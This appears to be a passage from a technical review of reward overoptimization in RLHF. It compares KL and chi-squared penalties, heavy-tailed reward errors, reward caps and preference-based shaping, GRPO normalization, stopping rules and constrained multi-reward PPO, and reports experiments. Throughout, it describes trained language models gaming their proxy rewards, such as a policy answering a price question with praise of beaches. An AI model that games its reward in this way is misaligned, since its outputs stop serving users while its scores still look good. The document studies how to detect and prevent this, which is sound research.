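| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 19% | 25% | 35% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0% | 29% | 61% | 10% | 1.02 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 0% | 13% | 83% | 4% | 1.57 |

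The chi-squared solution gives no probability to responses with rewards below a threshold, 0.56 in this example, and multiplies the probabilities of the others by a factor that grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. A target for the average reward therefore works much better here with a measure that penalizes large probability ratios.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest likelihood ratio with both penalties is about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) with the KL penalty alone. For R/β = 10, these are about 11 and 22,000. Using both penalties with a capped reward would therefore give a useful guarantee at a much smaller β than using the KL penalty alone.

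The main example has a safe answer worth 0.5, which the base policy gives half the time, and two very rare answers worth 1 and 0. If the comparison data include neither rare answer, the reward model can swap their values. When it does, and each rare answer has a base probability of 0.5%, the KL policy with β = 0.1 gives the worthless answer 60% of the time. A larger β reduces this, but the policy then gives the safe answer at most 83% of the time. With both penalties and β = 0.1, the policy gives the safe answer about 93% of the time.

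Huang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The win rates were:

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | With chi-squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
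| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The first row is the standard DPO setup, where the difference is not significant. The new penalty mainly protected against training for too long or with too small a β. Part of this protection comes from the new penalty being stronger overall, since models trained with it stayed much closer to the base policy at the same β.

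Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. In the four-response example, the correlation is 0.42. For the policy conditioned on r ≥ 2, the formula guarantees only that the true value will fall by no more than 0.48, although it actually rises by 1.02. The formula also gives no reason to stop at a particular reward. At a fixed distance from the base policy, a higher proxy reward always improves the guarantee.

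Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. For language models, they used a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The median was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without any penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so having a penalty mattered more than which one was used. The results with penalties are for the best penalty weights, which developers could not identify without the true reward, but the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of weights.

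The settings with many steps showed a different problem. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each state worked much better than penalizing changes in its actions. For a language model that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

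Distance from the base policy, however measured, does not show where the reward model is accurate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked a proxy reward model's comparisons against a gold model's. The proxy was right 75.9% of the time when its training data supported every token of a response in context, and 58.1% otherwise. Their method penalizes only unsupported tokens. They argue that both KL penalties and reward limits like those of Moskovitz and colleagues keep the policy near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable.

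### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then achieve any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

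The proof raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the policy otherwise unchanged. Suppose a base response exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10:

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
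| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

As t grows, the extreme responses become rarer but each brings more reward, so the gain stays at 15 while the KL divergence approaches zero. A larger c gives a larger gain, and the KL divergence still approaches zero. The new policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, so if the true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes and nearly all the extra proxy reward comes from error. Chi-squared divergence grows with t, so a penalty on it can prevent this.

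Capping the reward for each response also prevents it. With rewards capped at a, the extreme responses can add at most a · c/t to the average, which approaches zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues point out that maximizing a bounded function of the average reward minus a KL penalty does not help, because the policy can still get nearly all of the available reward from a few extreme responses with almost no KL penalty. A target for the average reward has the same flaw. Under a heavy tail, Z_λ is infinite for every positive λ, so the derivation above no longer works. Policies can meet the target while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, with no improvement in true value.

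Conditioning on a high reward threshold can fail too. Kwa and colleagues suggest it as a model of a satisficer that picks an acceptable action at random. They assume that the error in the reward is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does. As the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the accepted responses returns to the base policy's average, because almost all of them pass due to error.

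This theorem concerns the limit and does not rule out good results at moderate levels. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact 99.9% of the time, and otherwise adds an independent, heavy-tailed error of at least 10. Conditioning then gives these averages:

| Threshold | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 2.5 | 2.43 |
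| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.00 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 2 does well because good responses far outnumber scoring errors among the responses that pass. At a level of 4 it gains almost nothing, because errors outnumber good responses by about 30 to 1. The safe range of levels therefore depends on how often the base policy produces good responses and how often the scorer makes large errors.

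### Whether reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value is unbounded above, then the true value at the optimum of KL-regularized training grows without bound as β approaches zero. In that case, a reward target would only reduce the gains in true value.

To see which case is more realistic, they examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model. The larger model's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. A normal distribution has light tails, which suggests that the errors in the scores are light-tailed too but does not prove it.

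They also searched for sequences to which the larger model gave extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so that sequence does not offer a large reward gain at low KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and cannot rule out one that does.

These results seem to conflict with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, since independent, light-tailed errors should not make the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this kind of dependence. If the true value V and the error X are jointly normal, each additional point of proxy reward changes the true value on average by

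(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X))

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, so the true value keeps rising with the proxy reward. But suppose the true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, meaning that the scorer tends to overrate worse responses. Each additional point of proxy reward then lowers the true value by 0.25, so harm does not require heavy tails.

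They also analyze a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur on responses with low true value. Raising the threshold then drives the true value to its minimum instead of back to the base policy's average, and errors with lighter tails cause a faster decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had attributed the difference between useless and harmful overoptimization to the tail of the error, but these results show that the error's relation to the true value also matters.

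Zhang and colleagues tested the role of heavy tails by using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on altered rewards. They raised a small reward model's scores to a power of up to 10 and kept their signs, which made extreme scores far more extreme without changing the order of the responses. When they trained on these rewards with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and leveled off. They used the same penalty weight at every order, so part of the improvement may come from higher orders penalizing more strongly. The heavy tails were also artificial, since common reward models usually give light-tailed scores on familiar prompts.

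Changing rewards in this way would not affect a quantilizer or best-of-n sampling, because both use only the order of the responses. It also would not change which responses reach a cap, provided developers transformed the cap as well. But with a KL penalty, the result depends on the size of every difference between scores.

A cap can do harm when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profit may come largely from a few very large gains. If developers limit its reward to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large gain from an enormous one, or a large loss from a ruinous one. The one-sided cap min(r, a) avoids the problem with losses because it leaves them at their full size.

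## Experiments with capped and saturating rewards

The earlier calculations suggest that capping each response's reward should limit reward hacking if honest responses can reach the cap. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested caps and similar changes to the reward in training runs. The reward that worked best levels off gradually as a response's score rises above that of a typical base-policy response. It largely prevented overoptimization with one family of algorithms but helped less with GRPO.

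### Changing the reward in training

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the better responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset of response pairs, to get the base policy. They trained a reward model on the same data, and it picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. They then optimized the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a partly written response will earn. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the base policy's.

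With the unshaped reward, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. When a user asked the resulting model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, for example, it praised Caribbean beaches and resorts instead. Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Lowering a hard ceiling on the reward, as in min(r, 5), had a similar effect.

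A ceiling of 5 applies to every prompt, although the reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. The method that Fu and colleagues propose, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response that the base policy wrote to the same prompt:

PAR reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The PAR reward is the earlier formula for preference probabilities, applied to the response and the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores four points higher gets 0.98. Fu and colleagues average the reward over ten reference responses by default, but using one worked about as well. Applying the sigmoid function σ to the raw score, without subtracting a reference score, worked much worse.

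The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, after one pass through the training data. The win rates are against the base policy and adjust for response length. Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

| Training | Reward | Win rate | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | none | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2,008 |
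| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Standardizing | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − high reference score) | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − running minimum) / running range | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The log-sigmoid reward comes from a 2024 paper by Zihao Wang and colleagues on combining several rewards. Its win rate suggests it is worse than the base policy, but on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, it scored 4.8 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the base policy and 5.1 for PAR. Fu and colleagues also tried three changes to the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, while the other two gave 0%.

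The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates what a careful developer would gain, because it compares the policies at the end of the run, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Instead, PAR keeps the policy good for longer. During a second pass of training, the win rates for min-max scaling and the averaged reward model declined, while PAR's stayed fairly high and stable.

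### Why a bound is not enough

Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid centered three points above the reference score. It has the same upper limit of 1 as PAR, yet the policy began hacking the reward later in training. This is probably because nearly all of its reward is for improvements in a range where the reward model's predictions are poor. Those predictions tracked the judge's win rates up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, or a score about 1.4 points above the reference, but became much less reliable beyond that. Raising a response's score from 1.4 to 4 points above the reference adds only 0.18 to its PAR reward but 0.94 to its reward under the shifted sigmoid.

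PAR also has no cutoff at 0.8, but it adds little reward beyond that point. A developer who wanted a hard cap could set it there, although finding that point required an outside judge, much as the methods in the next section use true-value data to find their thresholds.

Clipping may also have failed because its ceiling moves with the policy. If rewards average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, clipping sets the ceiling at 3. Once the average reaches 4, the ceiling is 5, so the policy can keep raising its reward, as with the rising aspiration levels described earlier. Moving ceilings do not explain the overall pattern, however. Min-max scaling did well even though its maximum also rises whenever a response sets a new record, and the shifted sigmoid failed with a fixed ceiling.

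The slope of the reward fits the results better. In this implementation of PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so halving the differences between proxy rewards has the same effect on the balance between them as doubling β. The runs used a β of 0.005. The equivalent β for a response three points above the reference follows from each formula:

| Reward | Slope | Equivalent β | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
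| Unshaped | 1 | 0.005 | Severe hacking |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.75 | 0.007 | Hacking late in training |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.04 | 47.6% win rate |
| PAR | 0.045 | 0.11 | 70.8% win rate |

The log-sigmoid row assumes the reference scores have a standard deviation of 1. Clipping leaves the slope at 1 between its limits. Min-max scaling divides every difference by the running range, so a range of 20 points would give an equivalent β of 0.1. On this reading, PAR works partly as a KL penalty that strengthens as the reward rises. This is an inference from the formulas, and testing it would require comparing PAR with unshaped rewards at several larger values of β on the same benchmarks. The limit on likelihood ratios from the previous section cannot explain the result, because it is e²⁰⁰ when the reward range is 1 and β is 0.005.

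### Steadier value estimates

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to more stable training of the critic. PPO trains the critic to minimize its squared error, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training. The critic's predictions then become unreliable, and since PPO uses them to determine which tokens to reinforce, the policy's updates become too aggressive. In their runs, the critic's loss was much more stable with PAR than with unshaped rewards.

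They support this with a theorem that limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. But with their γ of 0.999, the limit is one million, which is too loose to explain anything. A simpler argument gives a useful limit. If the only reward is a number between 0 and 1 at the end of the response, its variance can't exceed 0.25.

Further experiments used four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and a different dataset of conversations. With PPO and unshaped rewards, three of the four models hacked the reward. In the two largest, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, the proxy reward later collapsed too, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented these collapses. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with or without PAR.

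When the proxy reward collapses, the policy is getting worse even at what training rewards, so the collapse is not overoptimization. An unstable critic can explain such a collapse, and PAR's success in preventing it supports Fu and colleagues' account. An aspiration level is meant to prevent overoptimization, which occurs before the collapse.

Two results suggest that the critic does not fully explain that stage. First, standardizing keeps the variance of the rewards near 1, which should make the critic's task easier, yet it failed almost completely. Second, Llama3.1-8B hacked its reward under GRPO, which has no critic. Its win rate with the unshaped reward fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. The same happened more mildly with PAR, where the win rate ended near 62%. Direct preference optimization reached about 74%.

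For the other models, PAR made little difference under GRPO. With or without PAR, training was stable for Gemma2-2B and led to mild hacking late in the run for Gemma2-9B. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly better without PAR (84%) than with it (81%). These results matter because methods without a critic, such as GRPO, dominate current practice, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

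People checked only a small part of this evidence. Two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses from a PAR run and preferred the trained policy's response about 70% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. They did not check responses from a run with unshaped rewards in this way.

### How group normalization undoes saturation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation could also explain the smaller effect. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Fu and colleagues did not test it.

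Four responses might get PAR rewards of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98, which differ very little because all four responses score far above the reference. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.98 and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.007, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The raw scores are 3.48, 3.89, 4.60 and 3.89 points above the reference, and without PAR their advantages would be −1.21, −0.18, 1.57 and −0.18. Training therefore favors the third response almost as strongly as if the reward did not level off. The KL penalty does not offset this, because GRPO applies it separately, after normalizing the rewards.

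PAR still has some effect when the scores in a group are far apart. If four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 10 points above the reference, the unshaped advantages are −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and 1.70, so only the highest-scoring response becomes more probable. With PAR they are −1.49, −0.25, 0.55 and 1.19, so the response two points above the reference also becomes more probable, and its advantage is closer to that of the highest-scoring response. This could be why PAR reduced the damage to Llama3.1-8B without preventing it.

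With a hard cap, by contrast, all responses in a group get the same reward once they reach the cap, so GRPO has no reward differences to magnify. With a cap of 3 points above the reference, every advantage in the first example is zero, and only the KL penalty still affects the policy.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found strong evidence that normalization can cancel the effect of capping a reward. Agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters earned 10 points for completing a household task in a text-based simulation, plus a bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The bonus could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But when every attempt in a group failed, most of the differences in reward came from the bonus, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scaled them up to full size. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing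 tasks. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, but removing only that division restored performance to the level of agents without the bonus.

That experiment added the bonus to an accurate reward, so the result does not show what would happen with PAR. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) comes closer, because it used a learned reward model of the usual kind. Dropping the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses, but it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: the minimum noise in a GRPO update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that image generators trained with GRPO hack their reward when it gives nearly equal scores to all the images in a group.

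If normalization is the cause, PAR should help more in a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Repeating the Llama3.1-8B runs with this version would separate this explanation from the one about the critic, because neither version of GRPO has a critic.

### Ceilings and saturation in larger models

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared a hard cap with a sigmoid on 8-billion-parameter models. Wang, Lin and colleagues used the rewards to steer each model's choice of words as it wrote, without changing its weights. They prove that if the original reward is accurate and the new reward must lie between 0 and B, the best choice is to give B to responses whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the resulting policy's average original reward. Their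 practical method replaces this sharp step with a sigmoid.

In one of their two comparisons, the average reward was 3.26 without shaping, 3.29 with a cap and 3.40 with their sigmoid. In the other, it was 3.10, 2.96 and 3.37. They conclude that capping reduces hacking but gives the best responses the same reward as merely good ones. These averages come from the reward model used in training, so they cannot show whether the capped responses were actually worse than the sigmoid ones or only scored lower on the proxy. GPT-4 rated the sigmoid responses equal to or better than the unshaped ones about 67% of the time, but it did not judge the capped responses.

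Some of the other results agree with those of Fu and colleagues. Standardizing rewards sometimes led to a lower average reward than the base model's. Min-max scaling worked well only in some settings, possibly because one extreme score squeezes all the others into a narrow range.

Rubric rewards show that an upper limit is different from an aspiration level. These rewards lie between 0 and 1, yet Mahmoud and colleagues found the same growth in wrongly credited criteria with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's training reward rose while its scores from stricter judges fell. The training judge sometimes gave credit for information that was missing from the response. A cap does not correct such errors, so a bad response can still receive the maximum reward.

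As expected with a hard cap, training stops for a prompt when every response in its group earns the maximum reward. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while accuracy leveled off.

Most researchers who report saturation treat it as a problem to fix. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial responses with a reward of 0 to groups in which every answer is correct, so that the correct answers get positive advantages again. With eight correct answers and one artificial failure, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.33. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a second model to write new rubrics as the policy learns to satisfy the old ones. Training past saturation makes sense when a program can check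 the answers, but with a faulty judge it could bring back the pressure that a cap is meant to remove.

### When to stop the run

Early stopping is a simpler way to limit optimization than a cap, but it ends training on all prompts at once, including those where the policy still has much to learn. A cap stops rewarding improvement only on prompts where the policy has reached it. Both methods require developers to know when the proxy reward has stopped being informative.

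Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off. With PAR, the win rate was still high around that point, so developers would not need repeated evaluations by an outside judge to decide when to stop. But part of the plateau comes from the sigmoid, which flattens the reward whether or not the responses are still improving.

Results with other rewards give less reason to trust the training reward. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when a panel of stronger judges rated a much earlier checkpoint highest. When the medical policy was trained with the weak judge, its score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that, for two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the training reward rose faster than the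 reward on new prompts throughout training. A plateau in training reward therefore does not show that performance elsewhere has peaked.

*EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when scores on a separate evaluation indicate overoptimization. In simulations that mixed healthy and hacked runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacked, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules, a fixed stopping point and a check for a plateau in the loss, either stopped far too many healthy runs or missed many more hacked ones. The method has not yet been tested on real training data, and it needs an evaluation that the policy has not learned to exploit.

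Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the policy write ten responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap was smallest at the same step where the panel's score peaked for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and 75 steps before the peak for the 32-billion-parameter model. Stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

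This signal cannot detect faults in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the medical run, so it gave no reason to stop. But judges who did not use the rubric mostly preferred the base model in that run.

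## Experiments with separate thresholds for several rewards

Developers often compute a reward by adding several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for style. A ceiling on the total does not control how the policy reaches it, so the style score can keep rising long after readers stop caring about style. Some researchers therefore set a threshold for each reward, much as Simon and Selten gave each goal its own aspiration level. Moskovitz and colleagues ran the closest early test of this idea in language-model training, using targets to keep two rewards from rising too far. Later work has mostly used thresholds as minimum standards, which do less to prevent overoptimization.

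### Two rewards for writing dialogue

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations in the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the model's line matches the line in the transcript, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. The average intent score is the share of lines with the right intent.

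They combined six other automatic measures into an evaluation score that stood in for true value. Three measure overlap with the line in the transcript, and three measure the variety and length of the model's lines. They wanted a score that would fall when either reward rose too far, and did not try to model human preferences. The score can be a poor guide to quality. In one conversation, a doctor is about to examine a patient with a sore throat. A reply that begins "What's wrong with your food?" scored 0.67, while one that begins "What's the matter?" scored 0.64. The experiment can therefore test whether targets prevent a decline in a chosen measure, but it provides little evidence about whether targets improve conversations.

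### Finding the proxy points

A reward's proxy point is where the true value starts to fall. To find it, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each reward alone, five times each, without a KL penalty. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and its peak gave a first estimate of the proxy point.

Such estimates can be wrong if the rewards are correlated. Suppose that two rewards, x and y, determine the true value:

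true value = (4x − x²) + (4y − y²)

The best value of each reward is 2. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, the true value peaks when x reaches 2.4, because until then the gain from y outweighs the loss from x. If the same happens when training on y alone, and developers set both targets at 2.4, the true value will be 7.68 instead of the maximum of 8.

The researchers therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards, leaving out regions with little data. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the separate estimates. This peak was a prediction and did not come from any single run, but when the researchers later used its two values as targets, the results were better than with the separate estimates.

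### Weights that respond to the targets

Training then has to bring both rewards to their targets. Each reward has its own adjustable weight, or Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training as in the earlier description of ξ-PPO:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current average reward)

With targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, if intent averaged 0.44 and METEOR averaged 0.24, the weight on intent would rise and the weight on METEOR would fall.

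The algorithm keeps each reward's weight between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 if the target is only a minimum. Closeness to the base policy gets a weight of 2 minus the sum of the two reward weights. When both reward weights are 0.9, closeness gets only 0.2, and training mostly raises the rewards. Once the policy meets its targets and both reward weights drop to 0.1, closeness gets 1.8, and training mostly pulls the policy back toward the base policy.

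If the policy can't reach its targets, both reward weights approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches 0. Training then maximizes the two rewards, which is the same problem that an unreachable aspiration level causes in other methods.

### Which version worked best

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five versions of PPO, running each one five times:

| Version | What training aims for | Evaluation score |
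| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of the rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | Below the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest squared distance from the targets | Below the best two |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence with each average reward at or above its target | Second best |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence with each average reward exactly at its target | Best by a small margin |
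| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum with each average reward at or below its target, and a limit on KL divergence | Below the best two |

PPO and PPO-SAT need fixed weights for the two rewards. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried ten sets of weights for each method and kept the best, since they had also used ten runs to find the proxy points.

In theory, ordinary PPO with the right weights could reach the same policy as ξ-PPO, because an average target is equivalent to some fixed weighting of the reward against the KL penalty. The advantage of ξ-PPO must therefore come from how it finds the weights. The researchers suggest that adjusting them as the policy trains works better than fixing them in advance.

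PPO-SAT may have done worse for a simpler reason, which the paper does not discuss. As written, the algorithm penalizes each line by the squared distance between its own reward and the target. The target for intent is 0.48, but a line's intent score is always 0 or 1. A line with the wrong intent therefore gets a penalty of 0.48², or 0.23, while one with the right intent gets 0.52², or 0.27, so this part of the reward slightly favors the wrong intent. Setting a target for each response makes little sense when the reward is pass-or-fail, unless the target is a pass.

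Average targets worked here, but they did badly in the earlier four-response example because a rare hack scored far more than any honest response. Neither reward in this experiment can go above 1, so a few extreme lines cannot raise the average much. The result may not hold for a learned reward model with a wider range of scores.

μ-PPO kept increasing the intent score past its proxy point, which was possible because its constraint only set a minimum. This may be why it ended slightly behind ξ-PPO. All-PPO kept both rewards below their targets, but its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down. Its weights swung widely during training, which probably hurt its results.

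The useful range for ξ-PPO's targets was narrow, at least in this task, since moving both by 10% in either direction worsened the results. With lower targets, about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent, the evaluation score rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. With higher targets, about 0.25 and 0.53, the policy raised the rewards past the point where they were useful, regardless of the KL divergence.

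### The cost of finding a threshold

Each normal run took 128,000 training steps, so finding the proxy points took about ten times as much training as the final run. Moskovitz and colleagues also measured the evaluation score 20 times in each of the ten runs, for a total of 200 measurements. This is easy with automatic measures. If people had to compare 500 pairs of responses for each measurement, they would have to make 100,000 comparisons, whereas OpenAI fitted the reward model for InstructGPT with comparisons on 33,000 prompts. The fitted surface kept its basic shape with only five measurements per run, which would reduce the number of comparisons to 25,000. Developers would still have to consider whether those comparisons would be more useful as training data for a better reward model.

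To save training time, the researchers also searched for targets within a single run, using Nelder–Mead search, a standard method for finding a maximum by trial and error. With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of targets. It trains the policy toward each pair and measures the evaluation score. It then drops the worst pair and tries a new one on the opposite side of the other two. For example, if the two better pairs of intent and METEOR targets are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), and the worst is (0.45, 0.16), the next pair is (0.45, 0.22). If this pair scores best so far, the search goes further in the same direction, and if it scores worse than the others, the search tries a pair closer in.

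A search run achieved strong results in 256,000 steps, while ξ-PPO took about 1.4 million, including the runs that located its targets. The task may have made this easy, because few pairs of targets were achievable and so one of the starting pairs may already have been fairly good. The search could also stop at a local peak, or pass through a better region without measuring the score there. When the researchers added a third reward, BLEU, the search beat PPO with a third as many total training steps. However, BLEU is also one of the six measures in their evaluation score, so in this test the policy trained directly on part of the score used to evaluate it.

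The search reduces the amount of training but still needs access to the true value. The researchers acknowledge that every method they tested has this weakness. A developer with such access could instead stop a run when the true value starts to fall. Separate targets have an advantage over early stopping when one reward passes its proxy point before another, because no single stopping time suits both. They would also save effort if developers could find them once and reuse them.

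Evidence that targets can be reused is limited. In runs three times the normal length, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO with its tuned weights, but one of the three ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the normal length. Its METEOR score fell below the target, and its evaluation score dropped. All these experiments used the same model and dataset, so they do not show whether a target found for one policy would suit another.

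### A steady reward with a changing true value

A learned reward model is a harder test, because a policy can find responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues tried constrained PPO in this setting as a baseline for their own method. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters on those pairs, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. For constrained PPO, they ran experiments to find the proxy reward at which overoptimization might begin, and constrained the proxy reward to stay below that level.

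The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins. As in the four-response example, policies with the same average reward can have very different true values.

In theory, only one policy meets each target while staying as close as possible to the base policy. Once training reached that policy, the gold score would stop changing. An actual run may never settle there, and Dai and colleagues report that the changing weights made training less stable.

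*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains this instability. While a reward is below its threshold, its weight keeps growing. By the time the policy reaches the threshold, the weight can be too large, so the policy overshoots. The weight then shrinks until the policy falls short again. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all steps approaches the solution, but developers usually deploy the last policy, which may be far from that average.

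A simple model shows how this can happen. Let x be the reward's distance above its threshold, and y the weight's distance above its correct value. At each step, the ordinary method makes these changes:

x increases by 0.1 · y, and y decreases by 0.1 · x

The point (x, y) circles the solution at (0, 0) and gets about 0.5% further from it at each step. After 100 steps, it is 64% further away than when it started.

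Li and colleagues propose first making a provisional update to predict where the policy and the weights are heading. The real update then uses the predicted values instead of the current ones. In the simple model, this brings the point about 0.5% closer at each step, so the distance shrinks by about 40% over 100 steps.

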